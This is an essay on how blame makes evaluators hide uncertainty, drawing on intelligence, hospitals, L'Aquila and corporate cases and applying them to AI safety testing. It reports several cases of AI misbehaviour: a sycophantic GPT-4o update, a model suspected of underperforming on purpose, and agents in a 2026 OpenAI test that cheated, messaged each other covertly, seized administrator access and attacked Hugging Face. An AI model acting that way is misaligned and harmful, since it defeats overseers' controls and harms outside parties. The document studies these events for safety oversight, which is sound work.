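The rest of the research is just as mixed. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews it to find out when accountability weakens people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a later survey by Tetlock and Mellers, lists several studies in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities or paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, accountable people clung harder to losing investments, let irrelevant details distract them or avoided options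 with unknown odds.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described the conditions under which accountability improves judgment. People need to know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They need to respect the audience they will answer to without knowing its views, and they need to be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

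AI evaluators normally know well in advance that they will have to justify their judgments. It is harder to hide the views of the people they answer to, because everyone at the company knows the launch date. After a scandal, those people may want to hear that a model is too dangerous, and the evaluators will know that too. Evaluators have also usually taken a position already, because they approved the previous model using similar tests. Calling those tests inadequate now would raise questions about that approval.

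It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to such workplaces. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found effects that differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountable managers sometimes emphasized the information that would be most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The 1989 experiment also does not seem to have been repeated in a large modern study, as Fischhoff's work on hindsight has, so the direction of its results is more reliable than their size.

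### From September 11 to Iraq's missing weapons

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs. In October 2002 the agencies judged, in a joint report called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, American forces searched for these weapons without success. Critics then blamed the agencies for inferring too much from the evidence they had.

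Tetlock and Mellers describe a pattern they call "accountability ping-pong". An agency punished for missing a threat lowers its threshold for warnings until critics punish it for false alarms, and then raises the threshold again. It doesn't get any better at telling real threats from harmless ones. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) sums up the rule analysts learn from this as "don't make the last mistake".

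The argument is plausible, and it fits the swings in child protection after Cleveland and Baby P. But Tetlock and Mellers admit that the accuracy curves they use to illustrate it are "purely speculative", because nobody knew how accurate the agencies were to begin with. The Iraq case also fits the argument less well than it first appears to.

The timing gives the argument some support. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the agencies' public assessments of Iraq were fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year, they still agreed that there was no direct evidence that Iraq had any chemical or biological weapons left, though it might have some stocks. Within months they were far more certain that it had them. But the government was also preparing for war in those months. The heaviest blame also came after the estimate, because the official commission on the September 11 attacks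 did not report until 2004, though politicians and newspapers had begun blaming the agencies much earlier.

In its 2005 *Case Study*, the WMD Commission, a separate presidential inquiry, traced the error about Iraq to an earlier embarrassment. In 1990 the agencies had expected Iraq to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer and had hidden the work. Chastened, some analysts later treated evidence against a weapons program as a sign that Iraq was hiding one. In effect, analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq bought aluminum tubes of the same size and material as those in rockets it had declared in 1996, most agencies decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium and called the rocket explanation a "cover story".

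This looks like an attempt not to repeat the last mistake, but that mistake was a decade old and had nothing to do with September 11. The explanation is also incomplete, because as late as 1997, six years after the embarrassment, the agencies still found no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The 1991 discovery also showed analysts that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they might have become more suspicious even if nobody had criticized them.

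British intelligence made much the same error, though it had not been blamed for September 11. *The Butler Report* of 2004, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, found that British assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons leaned toward the worst case and "used a different burden of proof". The two countries shared intelligence, so their errors were not independent. Still, American agencies could probably have misjudged Iraq's weapons even if they had not been blamed for the attacks.

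Analysts also told the commission that they had assumed the worst because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. This was a sensible reason to lower the threshold for a warning, but the analysts did not tell readers they had lowered it, so a precaution read like a finding of fact. An evaluator makes the same mistake by writing that a model is dangerous when the stakes are high but the tests show only that danger can't be ruled out.

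Political pressure is the main rival explanation for the analysts' certainty. The commission found no evidence of it. The analysts all denied that it had changed their judgments, but such denials are weak evidence, as they were in the English councils. Cirincione (2005), a critic of the commission, pointed to a passage deep in its report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning the reliability of Curveball. Curveball was the source of almost everything the agencies thought they knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories, and he had made it all up. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) argues that political pressure makes estimates sound unusually certain, because officials who are trying to win a public argument can't use cautious ones. If so, the analysts' certainty came more from knowing what their audience wanted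 than from blame for the previous failure.

Blame for September 11 may have nudged the agencies toward seeing threats, but the evidence that it caused the failure over Iraq is weak.

### How the doubts disappeared

Much of the estimate's false certainty arose because the agencies built judgments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the doubts about them. Some chemical weapons specialists had been drifting toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a program. Then Curveball's stories about biological weapons persuaded them that Iraq was probably hiding chemical weapons too. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgments, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51 percent (0.8³).

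A claim that a model can't help a criminal break into a bank might depend on the model's low test scores and on the assumptions that it didn't underperform on purpose and that nobody will later find a way to get better performance from it. If any of these is wrong, the claim fails.

Agreement between the agencies was also weaker than it looked. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but would not have concluded this without the aluminum tubes. The Department of Energy did not think the tubes were for enriching uranium, but thought Iraq's other activities were enough to reach the same conclusion. The estimate counted all three among the "most agencies" that believed it. Yet if the Department of Energy was right about the tubes, and the CIA was right that the other evidence was insufficient, there was no good case for that conclusion. Members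 of an AI company's advisory group could likewise agree to a release for conflicting reasons, if one trusts only the tests and another trusts only the safeguards.

The estimate contained many caveats. One was that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, but it came on page 13, after two statements that the program was under way again. When officials tried to align the summary with a paper for the public, they dropped phrases such as "we assess". An organization can therefore hedge in the body of a document, as Tetlock and Mellers would expect, and still give readers of the summary a firm answer.

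Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give probabilities and be scored on them. They point out that "quite possible" could mean anything from one in ten to seven in ten. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who believes an event has a 30 percent chance can expect an average penalty, over many such forecasts, of 0.21 for saying so (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), but 0.30 for saying that it won't happen. Evaluators at an AI company could make scored forecasts of small, frequent events, such as whether outside testers will break a particular safeguard within a month.

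### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release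 it.

It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The favorable results were less independent than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it thinks this may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then tested the update on users partly by counting their thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to please users would do well.

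This evidence outweighed the testers' impressions. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and the automated ones came with scores. Nobody had decided in advance how much unease should stop a launch. But the testers' hunch may seem more impressive in hindsight than it should have at the time. The newsletter adds that strange models are common in development and that it is very hard to tell what is wrong with them. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that later proved harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

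OpenAI says that positive signals from users drove the decision, and nothing in its account suggests that fear of blame did. The company called the release "the wrong call" without naming anyone responsible. But blame could easily lead to the same decision. An executive who releases a model with good scores can cite them if there is an inquiry, while one who delays it because a few colleagues feel uneasy has very little evidence to show an impatient boss.

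Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missed warnings as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is fair, but more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and sometimes let volunteers try an update before its general release, which should help it tell good updates from bad ones. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. That lowers the threshold for rejecting an update, much as Tetlock and Mellers would predict after a public miss.

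OpenAI's commitment to take testers' impressions seriously could also tempt testers to overstate them. A tester whose objection can delay a launch will have to defend it to colleagues who want to ship, and "slightly off" is hard to defend. The tester might then call the model unsafe, or say nothing. OpenAI will learn more from its testers if they can report vague worries without exaggerating them.

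## How blame leads people to hide uncertainty

A tester who keeps quiet about a vague worry isn't exactly lying, but an executive who reads the test report can't tell whether the tester had no worries or chose not to mention one. People can hide uncertainty in several ways, and some leave much less evidence than others.

### Four ways to hide a doubt

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model deliberately did badly on a test of its knowledge of dangerous viruses. The evaluator could avoid finding out by not running a follow-up test. Everything in the final report would be accurate, and its reader would have no way of knowing that a test was missing. Nobody could recover the evidence later, even with a court order, because the test was never run.

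Or the evaluator could mention the suspicion to a manager in the corridor and write nothing down. Readers of the report would then see the same firm conclusion as if nobody had doubted it. A few people at the company would know about the doubt, but they may forget it or leave, and the team that tests the next model would start without knowing about it.

A third possibility is to hedge until the statement can't be wrong, as Tetlock and Mellers think American intelligence agencies have learned to do. An evaluator who put the chance of danger at 2 percent and one who put it at 40 percent could both write that the model "may in some circumstances provide meaningful assistance", and a reader who saw that they were uncertain still couldn't tell how likely they thought the danger was.

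People can also fail to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a model gets around a network restriction during a test and a colleague happens to notice and shuts it down, the evaluator might fix the restriction and tell nobody. The safety record then looks clean, and the company misses a warning that came without serious harm. Because serious accidents are rare, near misses are often the best evidence a company has about whether its precautions work.

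Omitting a doubt from a report is a problem if the doubt could have changed the reader's decision, but a report that listed every passing worry would be unreadable. Fear of blame probably leads evaluators to omit doubts mainly from reports that favor release, since written doubts help protect an evaluator who advised against release.

### Mistakes and case files in child protection

In *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, Munro (2018) argues that social workers hide their mistakes when managers punish error. She thinks too many child protection agencies have what the sociologist Ron Westrum called a pathological culture, in which people suppress warnings and "shoot" those who bring bad news. She calls these agencies "risk-to-self averse" rather than risk-averse, because they avoid blame by moving the risk onto families or other professionals.

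Munro adds that social workers can come to believe they are more likely to be blamed for breaking a procedure than for working badly with a family. Workers who believe this have a good reason to write the case file to protect themselves from blame. They will record that they visited on time and completed the form. They are less likely to record that the father's answers seemed rehearsed, because no procedure requires this and an inquiry could later call it a missed warning sign.

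That last step is an inference, since Munro did not measure what social workers leave out of case files. Social workers can also be blamed for leaving things out. The regulator that suspended two of the social workers in Peter Connelly's case counted poor record-keeping against them. Fear of blame may therefore lead social workers to write longer files without being more candid.

Better evidence comes from a 2018 study of English hospitals by Armstrong and colleagues, which Munro cites. Staff used a tool that measured harm to patients and was meant to help them improve care. But they largely saw it as a way of handing out blame, and their fear was one reason they used it incorrectly.

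### Why better hospital wards reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher, set out to show that better hospital teams make fewer drug errors. She asked staff in eight hospital units to rate their nurse manager and their unit, then compared the ratings with the number of drug errors detected in each unit. Instead, units with better ratings had more detected errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

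Edmondson then had a second researcher, who didn't know what she had found or suspected, interview and observe the staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses thought it natural to document mistakes. One said the drugs were so toxic that "you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager". In the more punitive units, a nurse who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

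A fall in reported errors can therefore mean that a ward has become more dangerous. Suppose nurses make 100 errors a month and report 60 percent of them. A new manager starts punishing mistakes, and the share they report falls to 20 percent. Because nobody learns from the unreported errors, nurses make 110 the next month. They report only 22 of these, so the hospital's directors see a 63 percent fall in reported errors even though actual errors have risen by 10 percent.

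Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson had no independent count of all the errors people made. The better units might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. The second researcher's interviews make her explanation more convincing. But a low count isn't always a bad sign, since later research on nursing units linked safer working habits to fewer reported errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager.

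The differences Edmondson found were between units in the same hospital, typically groups of four to 20 people. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive's promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up may matter less than how a team's own manager reacts to bad news. Outsiders should also be careful when they compare companies, because one that discloses many near misses could be more dangerous than a rival that discloses none, or just more honest. When General Motors recalled a record number of vehicles after a scandal over faulty ignition switches, a U.S. senator called it "a good sign" at a hearing.

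### The scientists of L'Aquila

In early 2009 frequent small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician alarmed residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes. After a stronger tremor on March 30, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts for the next day. The experts concluded that nobody could predict an earthquake, that the region was among the most hazardous in Italy, and that a large earthquake was no more likely in the short term than before.

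Officials released those conclusions only after the disaster, according to EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015). Before that, residents had heard a press conference, held without the scientists, that the media took as reassuring. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Being told that an earthquake is "no more likely than before" should not reassure people much in one of the most hazardous parts of Italy, but they can easily hear it as a promise of safety. The writer David Wolman, quoted in AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014), observed that scientists who call something improbable know it may still happen, while many other people take the word to mean that it won't.

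In October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and one official to six years in prison each for manslaughter, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. *Opening Editorial*, a legal commentary on the case, argues that the court convicted them partly because they knew a small risk of a major earthquake remained and did not tell people. It disagrees with the many scientists abroad who thought the seven had been punished for failing to predict an earthquake. If the commentary is right, the court convicted them partly for something close to hiding uncertainty.

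An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, the former deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, but cut his sentence to two years. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the outcome seemed appropriate, because the scientists' analysis was technically correct and De Bernardinis had made the public statements that played down the risk (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*). Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

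Residents heard little about the risk before the L'Aquila earthquake because officials seem to have wanted to calm them, not because officials feared blame. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) argues that officials in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down dangers because they faced few consequences for being wrong. A threat of prosecution could have made such officials more candid.

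Scientists' reaction looks less healthy. On January 31, 2013, three months after the convictions, a mayor in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany evacuated a town center after a week of tremors. Fear spread, and neighboring authorities advised thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in schools, but no earthquake came. A spokesperson for the Civil Protection Department, quoted in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, blamed the trial. She said that scientists who thought the risk was between zero and 40 percent would now report 40, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

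That answer is cautious, but it hides uncertainty, because the mayor who hears "40 percent" learns neither the range nor the scientists' best guess. Still, the spokesperson was describing what she thought scientists did and gave no example. The president of Italy's geophysics institute partly blamed poor communication between the levels of government that night. In January 1985, long before the trial, people in Garfagnana had also left their homes for an earthquake that never came. Critics then accused the civil protection service of causing a false alarm, according to Blitz Quotidiano (2013).

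In *Sciencequake* (2013), Tipaldo, Carriero and Pizzo surveyed 379 Italian researchers eight months after the convictions. They recruited 138 through the geophysics institute and 241 through a wider mailing list. Among those recruited through the institute, 93.4 percent thought the ruling had made scientists less available to give opinions in official settings, as did 82.4 percent of the others. About 70 percent thought the same about speaking to the public.

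These figures are high, but the questions were about scientists in general, and respondents may have been expressing anger at the verdict. Only 16.4 percent of the wider mailing list replied. The survey also came before the acquittals, so it can't show whether the reluctance lasted. Comparing the advice Italian scientists gave officials before and after the trial would provide much better evidence, but there seems to be no study that does this.

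The political scientist Christopher Hood includes declining to advise in his list of ways people avoid blame. *Implications of legal scrutiny processes* (Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues, 2015) applies his list to the management of volcanic risk, where experts can also shift the blame to somebody else or follow the rulebook to the letter. An AI evaluator could similarly report only test scores and refuse to say what they mean. The chief executive would then have to interpret the scores without help from the person who understands them best.

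### Lawyers and written doubts

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant internal documents, a process called discovery. Regulators can also demand documents. A good safety team may need an evaluator to write "I'm not convinced this safeguard works," but a plaintiff's lawyer would hope to find that note, so the company's own lawyers have a reason to discourage such notes.

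Employees can avoid recording safety discussions even when no one has ordered them to, as some did at General Motors. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated why the company had taken years to fix an ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths. A 2008 presentation had taught employees to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* points out that Valukas treated this belief as an urban myth.

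The evidence of interference by lawyers is more direct at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal research on how the company's products harmed teenagers' mental health. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta until 2024, told a Senate committee that after the disclosure, researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

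In one of Jason Sattizahn's studies, 44 percent of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He says Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" for it to know, told him to describe the problem as industry-wide, and had recordings and notes destroyed. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he also says lawyers edited nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

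Meta denies much of this. It says that its lawyers never edit results and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage (2025), another former Meta researcher, quotes the company's argument that there is nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers. Sattizahn is also a committed critic of the company.

But Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court has read some of the messages, which date from 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work to reduce the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege because she found probable cause to believe that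 this advice furthered misconduct, but she did not decide whether it had. A federal judge in California later declined to apply the exception to certain other documents about Meta's research (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*).

Nobody seems to have published evidence that lawyers at an AI company told evaluators to leave doubts out of a safety report. Meta develops AI models, but the allegations against it are about social media and virtual reality. The nearest example is from Google DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff in London have complained about legally binding secrecy rules. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covers the same complaint. Such rules limit what outsiders hear, but evaluators could still be frank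 in internal reports.

The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because Meta's messages became public only through litigation. But AI companies do publish some embarrassing doubts. OpenAI admitted, for example, that its monitors could miss Astra underperforming on purpose, so its lawyers evidently haven't removed everything that a plaintiff could use.

### When hiding a doubt costs more than admitting it

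Concealment can have serious consequences if somebody discovers it. General Motors dismissed 15 employees after the Valukas report, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states, some of which accused it of misleading the public about the risks to children. It must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The states also objected to the design of Meta's products, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was for concealment.

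Involving a lawyer may not keep a deleted doubt secret either. In a hearing before the settlement, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which the company can't withhold. Even if the lawyer's instruction stayed secret, a witness could generally describe what the report contained before the change, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

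Duties to publish make it riskier to stay silent about doubts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids their developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publishes a confident safety case while its evaluators privately doubt it could break this law.

Heavier penalties for concealment deter some kinds of hiding better than others. Suppose that after an incident, a company would face a penalty of 10 for a written doubt and 30 for a discovered concealment. Hiding the doubt carries the lower expected penalty if the chance of discovery is less than one in three. Editing a report leaves behind earlier drafts, messages and colleagues who remember, so discovery is fairly likely. Never running the test leaves almost no trace. A company that fears discovery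 might therefore avoid tests that could produce bad results instead of deleting the results afterwards, which would be worse for everyone. Sattizahn's account of the missing questions about emotional harm would fit this pattern.

### How to detect hidden uncertainty

Before a report is released, an outside assessor could privately ask each evaluator how likely its main conclusion is to be wrong. If the report concludes that serious misuse won't happen and puts the chance of being wrong below 1 percent, but the evaluators' median private answer is 10 percent, somebody has probably left a doubt out of the report. The assessor should ask again after the team has discussed the evidence, because the discussion may have resolved the doubt.

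But private forecasts are also written records, so evaluators who fear blame may understate their doubts there too. Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomized response. The assessor asks evaluators whether they left an important doubt out of their last report. Each one secretly tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't prove that any particular person left out a doubt. If 240 of 400 people answer yes, about 200 of those answers come from the coin. The other 40 come from the roughly 200 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20 percent of evaluators left out an important doubt. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With only 20 evaluators it would be more than 40 points, so the survey would have to cover many companies at once.

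An assessor could also compare early drafts with final reports. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge did something similar in the Meta litigation in May 2026, ordering the company to hand over the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed. For an AI safety report, the assessor would list every doubt in the first draft and find out why any were removed. Removing a doubt was reasonable if a new test had resolved it, but if the removal followed a comment from a manager or lawyer, with no new evidence, the uncertainty was hidden. The method will work best on reports that evaluators wrote before they knew about the comparison, because afterward they may leave their doubts out of the first draft too.

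For near misses, the assessor needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose staff report 20 near misses in a month, an independent search of the computer logs finds 30, and six appear on both lists. Staff reported six of the 30 in the logs, or 20 percent. If they reported the same share of all near misses, their 20 reports suggest a total of about 100. The true number is probably higher, because the most obvious events are likely to appear on both lists. If staff reports halve after a scandal while the search still finds 30 events a month, people have probably become less willing to report.

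Tests that nobody ran are the hardest to detect. Evaluators could give an outsider their test plan in advance, so that the outsider can ask about any tests they drop. The outsider would have to draw up a separate list of tests, without seeing the company's, to catch dangers the plan never covered. This would also catch seemingly innocent omissions, such as the missing sycophancy test before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

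## Who has been blamed for AI incidents, and what followed for safety staff

After an AI system does harm, people may blame the company, its executives, the employees who evaluated the system or the AI itself. A fine against the company may not affect an evaluator, but the dismissal of a close colleague could change what a whole team is willing to write down.

### Incidents that nobody answered for

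*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines who responds after an AI system goes wrong. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 4,743 press reports on 962 incidents in March 2025. The incidents range from Tesla crashes to scams with cloned voices. In almost 45 percent of them, the same organization had built and deployed the system, so it was fairly clear who should answer for the incident.

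Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports that contain a response from whoever was responsible. They had marked 163 reports, about 48 incidents, but only five (3 percent) turned out to be official statements that a company had volunteered. Those companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they would change. Some of the other reports recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers had said. In others, a spokesperson had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming somebody else. One developer, whose sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

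Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Working from the study's percentages, about 4 percent of incidents with a single organization behind them had a marked response, compared with about 15 percent of those where nobody knew who had built or used the system. Most of the incidents in this second group involved deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings), and the response usually came from angry parents, celebrities or legislators. The victim's status may matter too. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot Tay published racist messages, but opened an official inquiry within a month when it harmed another organization.

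These percentages don't describe AI harm in general, because the database depends on English-language news and a few volunteers. It records victims, developers and operators, but not the employees who tested a system, so it can't show how often companies punish those employees. Still, an evaluator who read it in early 2025 would have found little reason to expect public blame. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was more likely to draw public blame, because the victim was a well-known company and OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

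### Blame that starts with the AI

Some people blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two cases, dividing the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the participants to divide it again.

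At first, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. Once they could no longer do so, they disagreed about where its share should go. Three of them had started with identical verdicts in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
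| Second verdict, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second verdict, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. B scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. C blamed the company less than before, although the company had made the AI available. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73 percent moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Most of those people did roughly what B did. If we count only verdicts that went beyond scaling up, the figure is 27 percent.

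None of the cases included an evaluator. But when an AI does harm during a safety test, the person closest to being its "user" is the evaluator who started the test. Nguyen and colleagues compare the shift in blame to what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility. An evaluator could end up in that position. Jurors might instead treat an employee as part of the company, as the law normally does when an employee is negligent. We can't tell from this experiment which they would do.

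### The break-in and the decision to restart

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It gave tasks to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that can work on their own for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

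They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. But OpenAI was not using such a grader, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

METR's report is the most detailed outside account of the break-in, but it focuses on the agents rather than the people in charge of them. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine how the company ran its own investigation or what it planned to change. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch.

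The report does date one human decision, OpenAI's approval of a restart on July 7. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on June 26. On July 4 they used that system so heavily that it broke down, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system before approving the restart. Agents were exchanging messages again by July 8, and on July 11 they began the attack on Hugging Face.

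The bad outcome alone doesn't tell us whether the go/no-go approval on July 7 was overconfident. Agents had already broken through one control, and OpenAI gave them another chance after three days. In hindsight, the June events look like an early sign of what happened in July, but on July 7 they may have looked like a software flaw that engineers had found and fixed. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know whether the people who approved it knew that the agents had been communicating, and how often similar flaws had led to nothing worse.

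Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the restart, because the public outcry came afterward. Commercial pressure is a better one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the two employees did not hide their doubts, and the executives carried on after hearing them.

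### Lawsuits, subpoenas and the people they reach

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, arguing that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Florida had sued in June, and eight other state attorneys general had sued a month before California. Those earlier suits allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They show how much legal trouble OpenAI is in, but they don't blame it for the break-in.

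In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Executives who testify have to answer in person, which is closer to what happened to Sharon Shoesmith than a fine against a company would be.

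No evaluator has become a public target like the social workers in Peter Connelly's case, but the lawsuits could affect evaluators because their documents could be used as evidence. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California's lawyers would want messages in which employees predicted something like it, and the two employees' warnings would be ideal. Those warnings may hurt OpenAI in court, but they protect the two who gave them, since nobody will accuse them of missing the danger.

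### Whether OpenAI became too cautious

After the two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September because it had found that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On September 28 it delayed a new version of Astra, GPT-6.1, because of concerns from its own researchers (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

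The delay could reflect either excessive caution after a scandal or learning from one. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. A company that had learned a specific lesson from the break-in would worry about persistence in its next model, but so would a company afraid of a second scandal, because a repeat would look inexcusable. We can't tell from the delay which explanation is right, though Jain's reason is specific enough to make learning more likely.

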